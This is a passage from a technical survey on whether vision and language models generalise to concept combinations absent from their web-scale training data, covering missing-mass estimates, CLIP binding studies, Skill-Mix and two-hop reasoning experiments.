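*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls the quantity on the left the *missing mass*, and defines the estimator as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. The estimator works because any item in the sample could have arrived last, and it would have been new on arrival only if it appears exactly once. If 5% of the sample consists of such items, then 5% of the possible last arrivals would have been new. The next arrival comes from the same source, so its chance of being new should be about the same.

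Suppose a sample from the opening grid of three colours and three shapes contains ten pictures: four red squares, three blue circles, one green square, one red circle and one blue triangle. Three combinations appear once, so the estimated chance that the next picture shows a new combination is 3/10, or 30%. Four of the nine cells, or 44%, are empty. The chance of a new combination is lower than the share of empty cells because the combinations a sample misses tend to be uncommon. With a large vocabulary, a dataset can lack nearly every possible combination even though new ones make up only a small percentage of the examples that come next.

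Ten pictures give a very rough estimate, but with large samples, chance matters little. With a million independent draws, the probability that the true missing mass is more than one percentage point above its average is less than e^−100. The assumptions are a bigger problem. Web data contains many copies, which make the estimate too low, because a caption that appears on two sites no longer counts as seen once, even though the second copy adds nothing new. The estimate also applies only to further draws from the same source. A small missing mass for web captions is weak evidence that people will rarely ask a model for unseen combinations, because their requests come from a different distribution.

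The share of new combinations can fall very slowly as data accumulates. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on roughly 50 million tokens, or word fragments. They then took two-token contexts in held-out text that had also occurred in training, and measured how often the next token had never followed that context in training. This share fell roughly in proportion to F^−0.23, where F is the number of times the context occurred in training. At that rate, halving the share takes about 20 times as many occurrences, and the share for a context seen 1,000 times is still about a fifth of the share for one seen once. This compares contexts of different frequency within one small corpus, so the rate may be different for a growing web dataset.

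The Good–Turing estimate measures how often new things appear, and it indicates an error rate only where a model can't work out the new thing from what it already knows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of birthdays in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to give false answers for at least 20% of birthday facts. Birthdays are close to the worst case, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. A model that has learned about redness and triangles, by contrast, already has most of what it needs for a red triangle.

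### Rare concepts and rare facts

A model may also do badly on things that appear only rarely in its training data. Udandarao and colleagues tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators and found that performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples brought the same improvement. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 gains ten points, the next ten points require 9,000 more examples, and the ten after that require 90,000 more.

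The relationship held up when they removed the 50 million examples most similar to the test images from the 200 million used for training, and when they used models trained only on synthetic data. They then built a test from the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was narrowing for higher-capacity models.

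Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) reported the corresponding early result for language models in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, they removed the relevant ones for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy dropped substantially on the questions that originally had many relevant documents.

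The study counted documents that mentioned the person and the place together. When there were fewer than five, the number of documents about either one no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly. A model can train on many documents about Dante and many about Florence without learning that he was born there. A birthplace, like a birthday, can't be worked out from other facts about the person and the place, so results about such facts don't transfer neatly to combinations like the red triangle, where the parts determine the answer.

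Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That forecast has aged badly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if a model could usually supply it when given the original text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The remaining difficulty was recall, which they tested by asking about each fact in different wordings and in both directions. The table compares facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages for Gemini-3-Pro:

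| | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled after thinking | About 96% | About 83% |

"Thinking" means that the model generates intermediate text before it answers. Rarity still matters, but much of its effect is now on what models can retrieve rather than what they store. Calderon and colleagues note that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so models may do worse on more obscure ones. But a model doesn't always have to rely on memory. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models a paragraph containing the answer, accuracy on rare facts rose dramatically and was higher than on common ones.

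Developers have also begun to rebalance web data. The developers of Seed1.5-VL added examples from less frequent domains to make the distribution more even. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a set of 85 million image-text pairs, built by matching each image to its nearest concepts and making images with rare concepts more likely to be selected. But these methods balance single concepts, so a dataset with equal numbers of apples, seats, tiny things and melted things may still have no melted apple. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) notes that balancing is harder when each caption joins several concepts. In its experiments with image generators, adding examples without changing their distribution did not improve the models' ability to combine concepts, much as in the toy experiments.

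### Which gaps matter

Many of the empty cells don't need to be filled. Uselis and colleagues illustrate their grid by crossing seats, apples, beds and cheese with the words tiny, liquid, melted and electric, but a model doesn't need to handle electric cheese. Qu and Xie had to filter out non-English words and abstract ones such as "success" before they could get pictures of their word pairs.

Suppose that only one set of words in a thousand makes sense. There would then be 1.7 billion sensible triples, and the 400 million ten-word captions could include each one 28 times. But there would also be 9.3 trillion sensible sets of four, and the captions would have room for less than 1% of them. Excluding nonsense therefore extends the possible coverage by roughly one factor. It could extend it further if the sensible share shrinks as sets get larger, which seems likely, though nobody has measured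 it. The objection that most combinations are nonsense applies less to the captions that Wiedemer and colleagues tested, because they describe scenes that existed.

A model also doesn't have to see every object against every background if the background makes no difference to the answer. With nine factors of ten values each, a billion combinations reduce to a thousand if only three of the factors matter. This argument works for a model that has already learned which factors to ignore, but a model can also learn to use an irrelevant factor as a shortcut, like colour in the opening grid. It learns to ignore colour from examples where the colour changes while the shape stays the same.

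Web data seems much more likely to show each concept with several different partners than to contain every combination. A word that appears in 10,000 ten-word captions appears alongside 90,000 other words, counting repeats. Six partners per value were enough for the shapes and colours in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, and captions would have to be extremely repetitive to leave a word with fewer. In the ideal case from the toy experiments, where a representation is perfectly additive, 82 well-chosen combinations would be enough for all nine factors. So most of the 1.7 trillion triples could be missing without harm. The concern is greater for much rarer concepts, and for common ones whose partners are all alike in some way that matters.

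### One in a million, a billion times a day

The missing combinations may also rarely come up. This is probably true for most everyday purposes, and the Good–Turing estimate shows that it can be true even when almost every cell is empty. But the number of times they come up is this low rate multiplied by the amount of use. The numbers in the following calculation are illustrative, not measured.

1. A system handles a billion requests a day, and a particular combination of circumstances occurs in one request per million. It comes up 1,000 times a day, or 365,000 times a year.
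2. If there are 10,000 different combinations this rare, and they don't overlap, together they account for 1% of all requests, or 10 million a day.
3. A developer who tests the system on 100,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 90% chance of not including a given one of these combinations even once. A 95% chance of including it takes about 3 million requests.

Whether this is a problem depends on what an error costs. Suppose that the system makes cheap mistakes on 1% of ordinary requests, and expensive ones on half of the requests with one particular rare combination:

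| | Ordinary requests | One rare combination |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | About 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 50% |
| Errors a day | About 10 million | 500 |
| Cost of each error | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| Total cost a day | About $1 million | $5 million |

The rare combination raises the average error rate from 1% to about 1.00005%, a change no ordinary benchmark would detect, yet it accounts for five-sixths of the total cost. If each of its errors also cost ten cents, it would cost $50 a day, too little to matter. Two people may therefore agree about what web data contains but disagree about whether it covers "nearly everything that matters" if one is thinking about average accuracy and the other about the worst thing the system could do.

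Developers can often repair such a gap once they know about it. With 500 failures a day, they would probably find out quickly, provided the failures are visible and the first few are not disastrous. Finding and repairing gaps this way works less well for combinations that occur once in a billion requests, and hardly at all for failures that look like successes.

The 50% error rate is the least certain number in the table, because we can't get it by counting missing combinations. It is probably far too high for everyday objects, since CLIP did nearly as well on the new combinations in Wiedemer and colleagues' captions as on familiar ones.

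## Do image models trained on web data handle combinations they have not seen?

Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about CLIP. Wiedemer and colleagues found that it handles groups of objects it has never seen together about as well as familiar groups. Qu and Xie found that it recognises an object less reliably when the object appears with things it doesn't usually appear with. Both tested a CLIP model of the same design, trained on LAION-400M, so the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests.

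### Finding a picture from its objects

CLIP turns each picture and caption into a vector, and scores how well a picture and caption match by how closely their vectors point in the same direction. In their retrieval tests, Wiedemer and colleagues mainly measured Recall@10, the share of searches in which the right match is among the model's top ten results.

The models found photographs about as well from captions whose objects had never all appeared together in training as from other captions. They were slightly worse at finding captions for new combinations, but still did well overall. These results held for two kinds of network and for small and large training sets.

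Wiedemer and colleagues could predict success from how often each object occurred in training, ignoring how often the objects occurred together. If a caption mentions n objects with training frequencies f₁ to fₙ, they take the geometric mean:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose dogs occur in a million training examples and accordions in 100. The geometric mean of these counts is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is about 500,000. Having ten times as many examples of either object would multiply the geometric mean by about 3.2, but that would take nine million more examples for dogs and only 900 more for accordions. Rare objects are therefore the bottleneck, and Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often objects occur in training data.

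They chose this average because they assume that the model recognises each object independently:

P(success | dog and accordion) = P(success | dog) × P(success | accordion)

A simple search engine would work this way if it searched for pictures with a dog and then kept those with an accordion. If it finds 90% of dogs and 60% of accordions, it finds 54% of the pictures with both, whether or not it has processed that combination before. The geometric mean doesn't follow exactly from this assumption, because multiplying probabilities lowers the predicted success rate with every object added, while taking the nth root removes the effect of the number of objects.

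Still, the average predicted success on new combinations as well as familiar ones, which suggests that CLIP learned the objects separately even though many of them usually occur together. The test is lenient, however, because if only eight photographs in a collection contain an accordion, a model that recognises the accordion and ignores the dog will still put the right photograph in its top ten. This is less of a worry because the frequencies also predicted success when only the top-ranked result counted, but a model could pass even that test without recognising the dog if only one photograph contained an accordion, as may happen.

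### A music speaker with butter on it

Qu and Xie tested recognition instead of retrieval. They paired words for ImageNet classes with other words from LAION-400M's captions and sampled 200,000 pairs across a wide range of PMI, including pairs that never occur together. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, an image generator drew it, and CLIP classified the ImageNet object. CLIP recognised a music speaker with a cable but classified one with melting butter on it as a joystick. The two pairs' PMI values differ by 4.7. If the logarithms are natural, captions that mention a cable are about 110 times as likely to mention a speaker as captions that mention butter.

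Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Qu and Xie also describe this as a 30% relative difference, which implies accuracies of roughly 47% and 33%.

They then pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs and found a similar effect. They also tested LLaVA-1.5, which feeds CLIP's image features into a language model, on standard sets of questions about pictures. For each question, they averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in the question and its answer.

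| Test | Model | Correlation with PMI (r) | Gap between top and bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | CLIP | 0.97 | 14 points |
| Edited photographs | CLIP | 0.75 | 10 points |
| Open-ended questions | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.62 | 15 points |
| Questions about text in pictures | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.70 | 15 points |
| Yes/no questions | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.80 | 4 points |

Qu and Xie used word counts from LAION-400M, yet the effect was similar in a version of LLaVA built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private. Different web collections probably have similar gaps, since their long tails overlap.

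Increasing CLIP's size hardly helped, with the gap on generated pictures shrinking from 14.8 points to 13.4 across four model sizes. Training on edited photographs reduced the gap on new edited photographs from 10 points to 1, but made almost no difference on the generated pictures. CLIP seems to have learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual combinations in general.

### What a correlation of 0.97 measures

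Despite the correlation near 1, PMI is a weak predictor of whether CLIP gets an individual picture right. CLIP gets about a third of the least familiar pairs right and only about half of the most familiar ones. Accuracy rises by roughly 4 points per standard deviation of PMI, while the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome is about 49 points. Dividing the first by the second gives a correlation below 0.1 for individual pictures.

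Qu and Xie don't say how they calculated the 0.97, but they must have averaged accuracy over groups of pictures with similar PMI. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual pictures. With 20 groups of 10,000 pictures, for example, chance would shift each group's accuracy by only about half a point, so a steady rise of 14 points would look like a nearly straight line. Even a steady rise of three points would give a correlation of about 0.9.

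The 0.97 correlation therefore means that accuracy rises smoothly with PMI, and the 14-point gap measures how much it rises. That difference is large enough to matter, but PMI is still a poor predictor of whether CLIP will get a particular picture right.

### When context is evidence

Some of this effect might come from sensible use of context. It follows from the definition of PMI that, for words in captions:

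log P(speaker | butter) = log P(speaker) + PMI(speaker, butter)

PMI is thus how much seeing the butter should change the log-probability of a speaker, before looking at the speaker itself. Someone who sees a blurry yellow object on a breakfast table is right to guess that it's a banana. A model that can't see an object clearly but uses context well will also do better on high-PMI pairs than on low-PMI ones. Without CLIP's accuracy on the same objects shown alone, we can't tell how much of the 14-point difference arises because familiar pairings help and how much because unfamiliar ones hurt.

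The generated pictures are another possible problem. Qu and Xie found that their image generator drew realistic pictures even of low-PMI pairs, but acknowledge that it may do poorly on uncommon prompts. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 89% of generated pictures with unusual colours passed a quality check, but only 36% of those with unusual counts and 39% of those with unusual spatial relations did. Some of the rejected pictures were just ambiguous or badly drawn, but the rates are consistent with generators tending to produce familiar arrangements. The edited photographs mostly avoid this problem because the object CLIP has to name comes from a real photograph, and the gap with them was still 10 points.

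### How both results can hold

In the retrieval test, the caption names every relevant object, so both the dog and the accordion help the model find the right picture. In Qu and Xie's test, each label names only one object, and the other object in the picture is a distraction. If CLIP's vector for a picture is roughly the sum of a speaker vector and a butter vector, it will be close to the vector for "a speaker with butter" but further from the one for "a speaker". A cable might distract less because CLIP has learned to place cable vectors near speaker vectors.

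The scoring differs too. If butter moves "speaker" from first place to second among the possible labels, Qu and Xie's main measure counts this as an error, but Recall@10 counts a right answer in second place as a success. Scoring can't explain the whole difference in results, because accuracy also correlated with PMI when Qu and Xie accepted any of CLIP's top five labels.

Wiedemer and colleagues also define new combinations differently, since a caption can count as new even if every pair of its objects is common. They count a combination as familiar if it occurred even once, though CLIP probably learned little from one example in 400 million. If accuracy changes gradually with PMI, as Qu and Xie found, it should be similar for combinations seen once and those never seen.

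The two studies support different parts of the argument from web-scale data. Wiedemer and colleagues' results suggest that CLIP can recognise familiar objects in combinations that were not in its training data. But Qu and Xie's results show that an unusual combination can make errors more likely, even when both objects are common.

### How far CLIP's features add up

Uselis and colleagues tested whether four pretrained networks have the additive structure that made new combinations easy in their toy experiments. The networks included CLIP and DINOv2, the latter trained on images without captions. They kept each network fixed and estimated a vector for each factor value from two combinations containing it, which is enough in the ideal case. They then used the vectors to classify the remaining combinations.

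On every image set, the best network was more than 90% accurate on at least one factor, but no network was perfect. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. So these networks have some of the additive structure, and how much depends on the factor and the network.

Uselis and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the fixed features. The pretrained features worked better on unseen combinations than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but accuracy still improved as the classifiers trained on more combinations, so broad pretraining doesn't fully make up for narrow data at a later stage. "Unseen" here means new to the classifier. The pretraining data may have included many of the same combinations, so the experiment can't show how CLIP handles gaps in web data.

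Earlier work tried to find combinations that were missing from the web data. *CREPE* (2023) separated seen from unseen combinations for three widely used training sets. Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, paired 140 adjectives with 1,000 ImageNet objects and used an image generator to draw all 140,000 combinations. They removed pictures that didn't clearly show both the object and the attribute. They also searched public datasets and removed every combination whose two words appeared together in a caption, along with any picture that closely resembled one in those datasets.

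About 21,000 combinations remained, including a straw bathtub and a checkered platypus. CLIP models had to pick the right label from the whole list, and some did well. More training data generally helped, but its quality mattered too. A model trained on a filtered dataset beat one trained on the unfiltered version, which had 7 billion more images. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) retrained CLIP with some combinations withheld and found only a weak ability to generalize.

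The filtering probably made Abbasi and colleagues' test easier, because it kept only combinations that an image generator could draw clearly. Some of the models were also trained on private data that nobody outside the companies could search. Each picture was meant to show one object, so a model that detected straw and a bathtub didn't need to identify which object was made of straw.

### Knowing what goes with what

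Given a picture of a red square and a blue circle, a model that detects red, blue, a square and a circle has recognised their *presence*. To identify the square as the red one, it also needs *binding*, the ability to match each attribute to its object.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, define these abilities by the scores that a model gives to possible descriptions of a scene:

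- **Concept recognition (presence):** every colour and shape in the scene scores higher than every colour and shape that is absent.
- **Object recognition:** every object in the scene, such as "red square", scores higher than every absent combination, such as "blue square".

A model has binding if it can do both. The additive structure that helps with single objects isn't enough for this. To see why, let red be 1, blue 2, a square 3 and a circle 5:

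| Scene | Adding everything | Multiplying within each object, then adding |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1 + 3 + 2 + 5 = 11 | (1 × 3) + (2 × 5) = 13 |
| Blue square and red circle | 2 + 3 + 1 + 5 = 11 | (2 × 3) + (1 × 5) = 11 |

Adding vectors of any length gives both scenes the same total, so a model can't distinguish the scenes. Multiplying within each object keeps them distinct. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh found this kind of structure in models that learned to bind new combinations.

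CLIP has performed poorly at binding, or tracking which attribute goes with which object, since the early tests. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022), it did well on single objects such as a red cube but performed close to chance when it had to match attributes to objects. Yet *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* shows that CLIP's vectors do contain information about binding. A simple classifier trained on the picture vectors alone can identify the objects, with 96% accuracy in one of Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh's tests, but binding fails when CLIP compares pictures with captions.

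Their explanation is that CLIP has no general rule for combining a colour with a shape. They trained a small network to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, leaving some objects out of the training. They tested how well a classifier could identify colours, shapes and whole objects from the predicted vectors for scenes made only of the left-out objects. Once the training covered more than 30% of the objects, accuracy on individual colours and shapes was above 80%. Accuracy on whole objects never exceeded 20% with CLIP's image vectors. Other prediction methods gave a similar pattern.

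So CLIP's vector for a red square is little help in predicting its vector for a blue one. If CLIP has to learn each object more or less separately, its picture and caption vectors may match for familiar objects but not for new ones. However, CLIP may already have seen the left-out objects in training, even though they were new to the small network.

Binding can generalize when training data is varied enough. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh trained small CLIP-style models from scratch on scenes of up to two objects, then tested them on scenes made entirely of unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to bind new ones accurately, but with 2,500 or more, they needed only about 30%. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to almost perfect as the share of objects used in training rose from 30% to 40%. The models needed a much smaller share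 to recognise the separate attributes.

These results resemble those from the toy grids, and here too the share of combinations needed in training falls as the number of combinations grows. But binding requires more coverage than presence, and LAION-400M probably covers well under 30% of the combinations in a large vocabulary, because most of its grid of nouns and adjectives is empty. The required share might keep falling, though, for vocabularies larger than those in the experiment.

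### Why benchmark scores can mislead

*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (Peng, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) directly compared binding on seen and unseen combinations. Its synthetic scenes were divided into three groups, with all familiar bindings, some new bindings or all new bindings. Accuracy fell from each group to the next in all nine versions of CLIP tested. Wiedemer and colleagues had anticipated that their own results might not extend to binding, where a model can't treat each part independently.

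Standard benchmarks can miss this weakness. In the attribute test of ARO, a model is given a picture and must choose between two captions, such as "a black dog and a green sofa" and "a green dog and a black sofa". Although both captions contain the same words, a model could often choose correctly without binding colors to objects, or even looking at the picture, because black dogs are much more common in photographs than green ones.

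Peng and colleagues measured this by searching for the same bindings in COCO, which developers often use to fine-tune CLIP. They found an overlap for 79.8% of the correct captions but only 41.8% of the wrong ones. Consider a rule that ignores the picture, picks the caption with an overlap, and guesses if both or neither have one. Its expected score is 50% plus half the difference between the two rates:

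50% + (79.8% − 41.8%) / 2 = 69%

If the rates refer to individual bindings rather than whole captions, the same approach could score even higher. If each caption has two bindings that overlap independently, choosing the caption with more overlaps would score about 78%. Fine-tuning on COCO can teach a model which bindings are common, which would raise its score even if it learned nothing about how to bind.

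In all but 1.2% of the test samples, at least one binding overlapped with COCO. Peng and colleagues therefore looked separately at samples where either all or none of the bindings overlapped, since the rule does no better than chance on these. The models ranked differently on these samples. On two other benchmarks, accuracy was also lower for unseen bindings than for seen ones, although those results were noisier.

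COCO represents the fine-tuning data here, not the web, so the 1.2% does not estimate how much of the test is missing from web data. The share missing from LAION-400M is probably smaller because that dataset is far larger. This supports the first premise of the argument from web-scale data, that the training data contains most of the combinations models are tested on. It also makes benchmark scores weaker evidence that models can handle combinations absent from their training data.

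Other benchmarks have similar problems. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple rules that ignore the picture rival CLIP on most tests with one picture and two captions. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) finds that the top performers among recent versions of CLIP were all fine-tuned on COCO, the source of pictures for several of the benchmarks. The best model scored 86.9% on ARO. On Winoground, which requires matching two pictures to two captions made of the same words, the models scored 20% to 33%, compared with about 17% for guessing.

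### Newer multimodal models

Current models don't necessarily share CLIP's weaknesses. CLIP compares one vector for a whole picture with one for a caption, while many multimodal language models receive a vector for each small patch of the picture. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) found that the summary vector for a whole image holds less than half of the information about binding. A language model that receives the patch vectors may therefore recover bindings that CLIP's comparison misses.

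In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with photographs of three to six similar things, such as a row of cars in different colours. They asked models questions like "What color is the leftmost car?" and counted how often a model gave the colour of another car in the row.

| Model | Correct answers | Answers that fit another object in the row |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.4% | 34.0% |
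| LLaVA-OneVision | 72.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% |

The newer commercial models make far fewer binding errors than LLaVA-1.5, the model in Qu and Xie's study. In all seven models tested, most of the remaining errors came from the object next to the right one. *Auto-Comp* (2026) found a steeper decline, with Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 doing much worse on complex binding tasks than on simpler ones.

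Red and blue cars are common, so these errors don't depend on missing combinations. A model can make binding errors in scenes it has seen many times, and more web data of the same kind may not solve the problem, though a change in method might. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, fine-tuned models to process objects one at a time by giving the coordinates of each. This eliminated binding errors on their tasks and allowed the models to handle new combinations.

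Recent models still do worse on unusual combinations. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of generated pictures, all checked by hand. The pictures in each pair differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. The models had to choose the right number from four options, and their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures but 49.5% on the altered ones. The majority answer from people who saw each picture for a few seconds was right for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones.

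The models gave the usual number in 39.1% of their answers about altered pictures. Other errors made up 11.4%, only a little more than the 8.4% error rate on normal pictures. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy therefore came from answering with what is normally true, not from difficulty with counting. Context might make some of CLIP's errors reasonable, but not these, because people could easily see the extra ears.

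Blurring the rest of the picture, which made the animal harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some pictures had been altered. Models missed removed parts more often than added ones, so a table with three legs would probably cause more errors than one with five.

Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, but size did not eliminate the errors. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. The best open model, Gemma-4 with 31 billion parameters, reached 64.6% on altered pictures. The models took these tests with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Turning it on for four open models raised their average accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points. The researchers didn't report this comparison for the commercial models, which may gain more.

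Ordinary benchmark scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of a model's vision. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) removed the pictures from a set of questions about normal scenes, and the models it tested, which are older than those in *CounterCount*, still averaged over 95%. A model that answers this well without the pictures could get an almost perfect benchmark score and still fail on an unusual scene.

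None of these tests of newer models included a search of the training data for the tested combinations. Four-eared rabbits are presumably rare on the web, but some of the models may have been trained on pictures of them. Wiedemer and colleagues could tell which combinations were new because they had access to the training data of every model they tested. For commercial models, only the developers can do this.

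## Do language models handle combinations they cannot have seen?

We can sometimes tell that a combination is probably missing from a model's training data without searching the data, by calculating how many combinations are possible. If a test asks for a combination of several things picked at random from long lists, then as the number of things grows, most of the possible combinations soon become too rare for any dataset to contain. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for language models based on this principle.

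### Counting past the training data

Skill-Mix lists 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so a large model's training data almost certainly covers it. The test picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model must write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, using all k skills. One prompt asked for a passage about duelling with a self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4's answer described a victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". GPT-4 also graded the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its grades.

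There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, or 7.9 billion with the topic included. RedPajama, a public training set of 1.2 trillion tokens, has up to 50 billion sentences, so the number of combinations alone doesn't show that any are missing. The argument depends on how rare the skills are. Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common ones and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An average skill appears in at most 1.44% of short passages, and an average topic in at most 0.22%.
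2. If they appear independently, the chance that a passage contains five given skills and a given topic is 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022, or about 1.4 in a trillion.
3. Each of the 50 billion sentences could begin a passage, which gives about 0.07 expected passages per combination. The data therefore contains at most about 7% of the combinations.
4. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of them. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the data, about two-fifths of its successes were on combinations that weren't there.

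The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of skills. GPT-4's scores count the best of three attempts, and it got no credit for a skill it mentioned by name.

| Skills combined | Expected passages per combination | GPT-4's full marks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 95% |
| 3 | 330 | 66% |
| 4 | 5 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% |

The score fell most between four skills and five, which is also where the training data runs out of examples. This might mean that GPT-4 relied partly on passages it had seen, but fitting five skills into four sentences is also harder. When the common skills were included and the grading was more lenient, the score fell only from 52% to 36%.

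The five-skill result has a thin margin. The skill frequencies come from three-sentence passages, but a five-skill answer can have four sentences. If a skill's frequency rises in proportion to passage length, the expected number of passages per combination becomes 0.38, which is above GPT-4's 12% success rate, and the argument fails. For six skills, the same correction gives 0.035, still below GPT-4's 8%. Without the correction, a training set ten times the size of RedPajama would give 0.01 for six skills. The six-skill result therefore holds under either change but not both, and OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data. The samples were also small. Only about 40 of 100 random five-skill sets would avoid all the common skills, so the 12% is probably about five successes.

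Yu and colleagues found no similar evidence for any other model of the time. Most models failed to combine three skills even though their training data probably contained hundreds of examples of each such combination, so seeing a combination in training did not guarantee success on it.

The idea for the test came partly from Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They assume that each piece of text draws on a random handful of skills, and that a model's avoidable errors in predicting text show which skills it lacks. They also assume, based on earlier measurements, that these errors roughly halve when the model and its data grow tenfold. Under these assumptions, they prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

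With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion sets of four. A model that can handle even 10% of them must have learned to handle sets that were not in its training data. The theorem predicts that the ability to combine skills will grow with scale, but it doesn't explain how a network combines them. It also assumes that skills are mixed at random, which isn't how real writers use them.

### Practice at combining

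Practice on some combinations of skills can also make a model better at others. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two small models on 13,957 short texts written by GPT-4, each showing one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. They then tested the models on combinations of skills from other categories, such as logic and theory of mind.

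| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on the other categories | One skill | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 46% | 4% | 1% |
| After texts with one skill | 87% | 5% | 1% |
| After texts with one to three skills | 96% | 37% | 9% |

Fine-tuning on texts that each showed a single skill made the model much better at each skill but hardly helped it combine three. Fine-tuning on texts that combined skills helped it combine even skills that had never appeared together in the fine-tuning data. This fits the toy experiments, where variety in the combinations mattered more than extra examples of the parts. Still, success with five skills rose only to 2%.

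Reinforcement learning seems to help models with new combinations more than imitating worked examples does. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a 2026 study of chained functions, researchers trained models only on chains of three functions and tested them on new chains of two to eight. Accuracy was about 40 points higher on average after reinforcement learning than after imitation alone. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that when models trained by imitation got new combinations wrong, they often reused familiar structures, and that reinforcement learning reduced this bias. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a model learned to solve number puzzles using a family of arithmetic patterns that the researchers had left out of post-training, though such patterns are surely common in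 pretraining data.

These gains shrink when a task needs a new part as well as a new combination. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that the basic skills models had trained on transferred only weakly to building a data structure that requires splitting points along a chosen dimension, an operation missing from that training.

### Two facts and no room to write

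Someone who knows that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that he married Yoko Ono can name the spouse of the song's performer. A language model can write down "John Lennon" first and then recall his wife. If it has to answer immediately, it can combine the two facts only by doing both steps inside the network. A correct answer doesn't prove that it did this, because many web pages mention the song, Lennon and Ono together.

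In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore invented the facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The researchers made 693 such pairs of facts and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, with 30 phrasings of each question and answer. For 450 pairs, training also included a two-step question that required both facts, so that the models could learn to combine them. For the other 243, training included the two facts separately, and the two-step question appeared only in the test.

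The models recalled the separate facts and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps. Without writing them out, they performed at chance. Training the first fact into earlier layers of the network than the second did not help, and neither did training the network to represent the person in the middle. Other ways of learning the facts gave better results:

| How the model got the two facts | Direct answers to two-step questions |
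|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, the other known from pretraining | About 20% |

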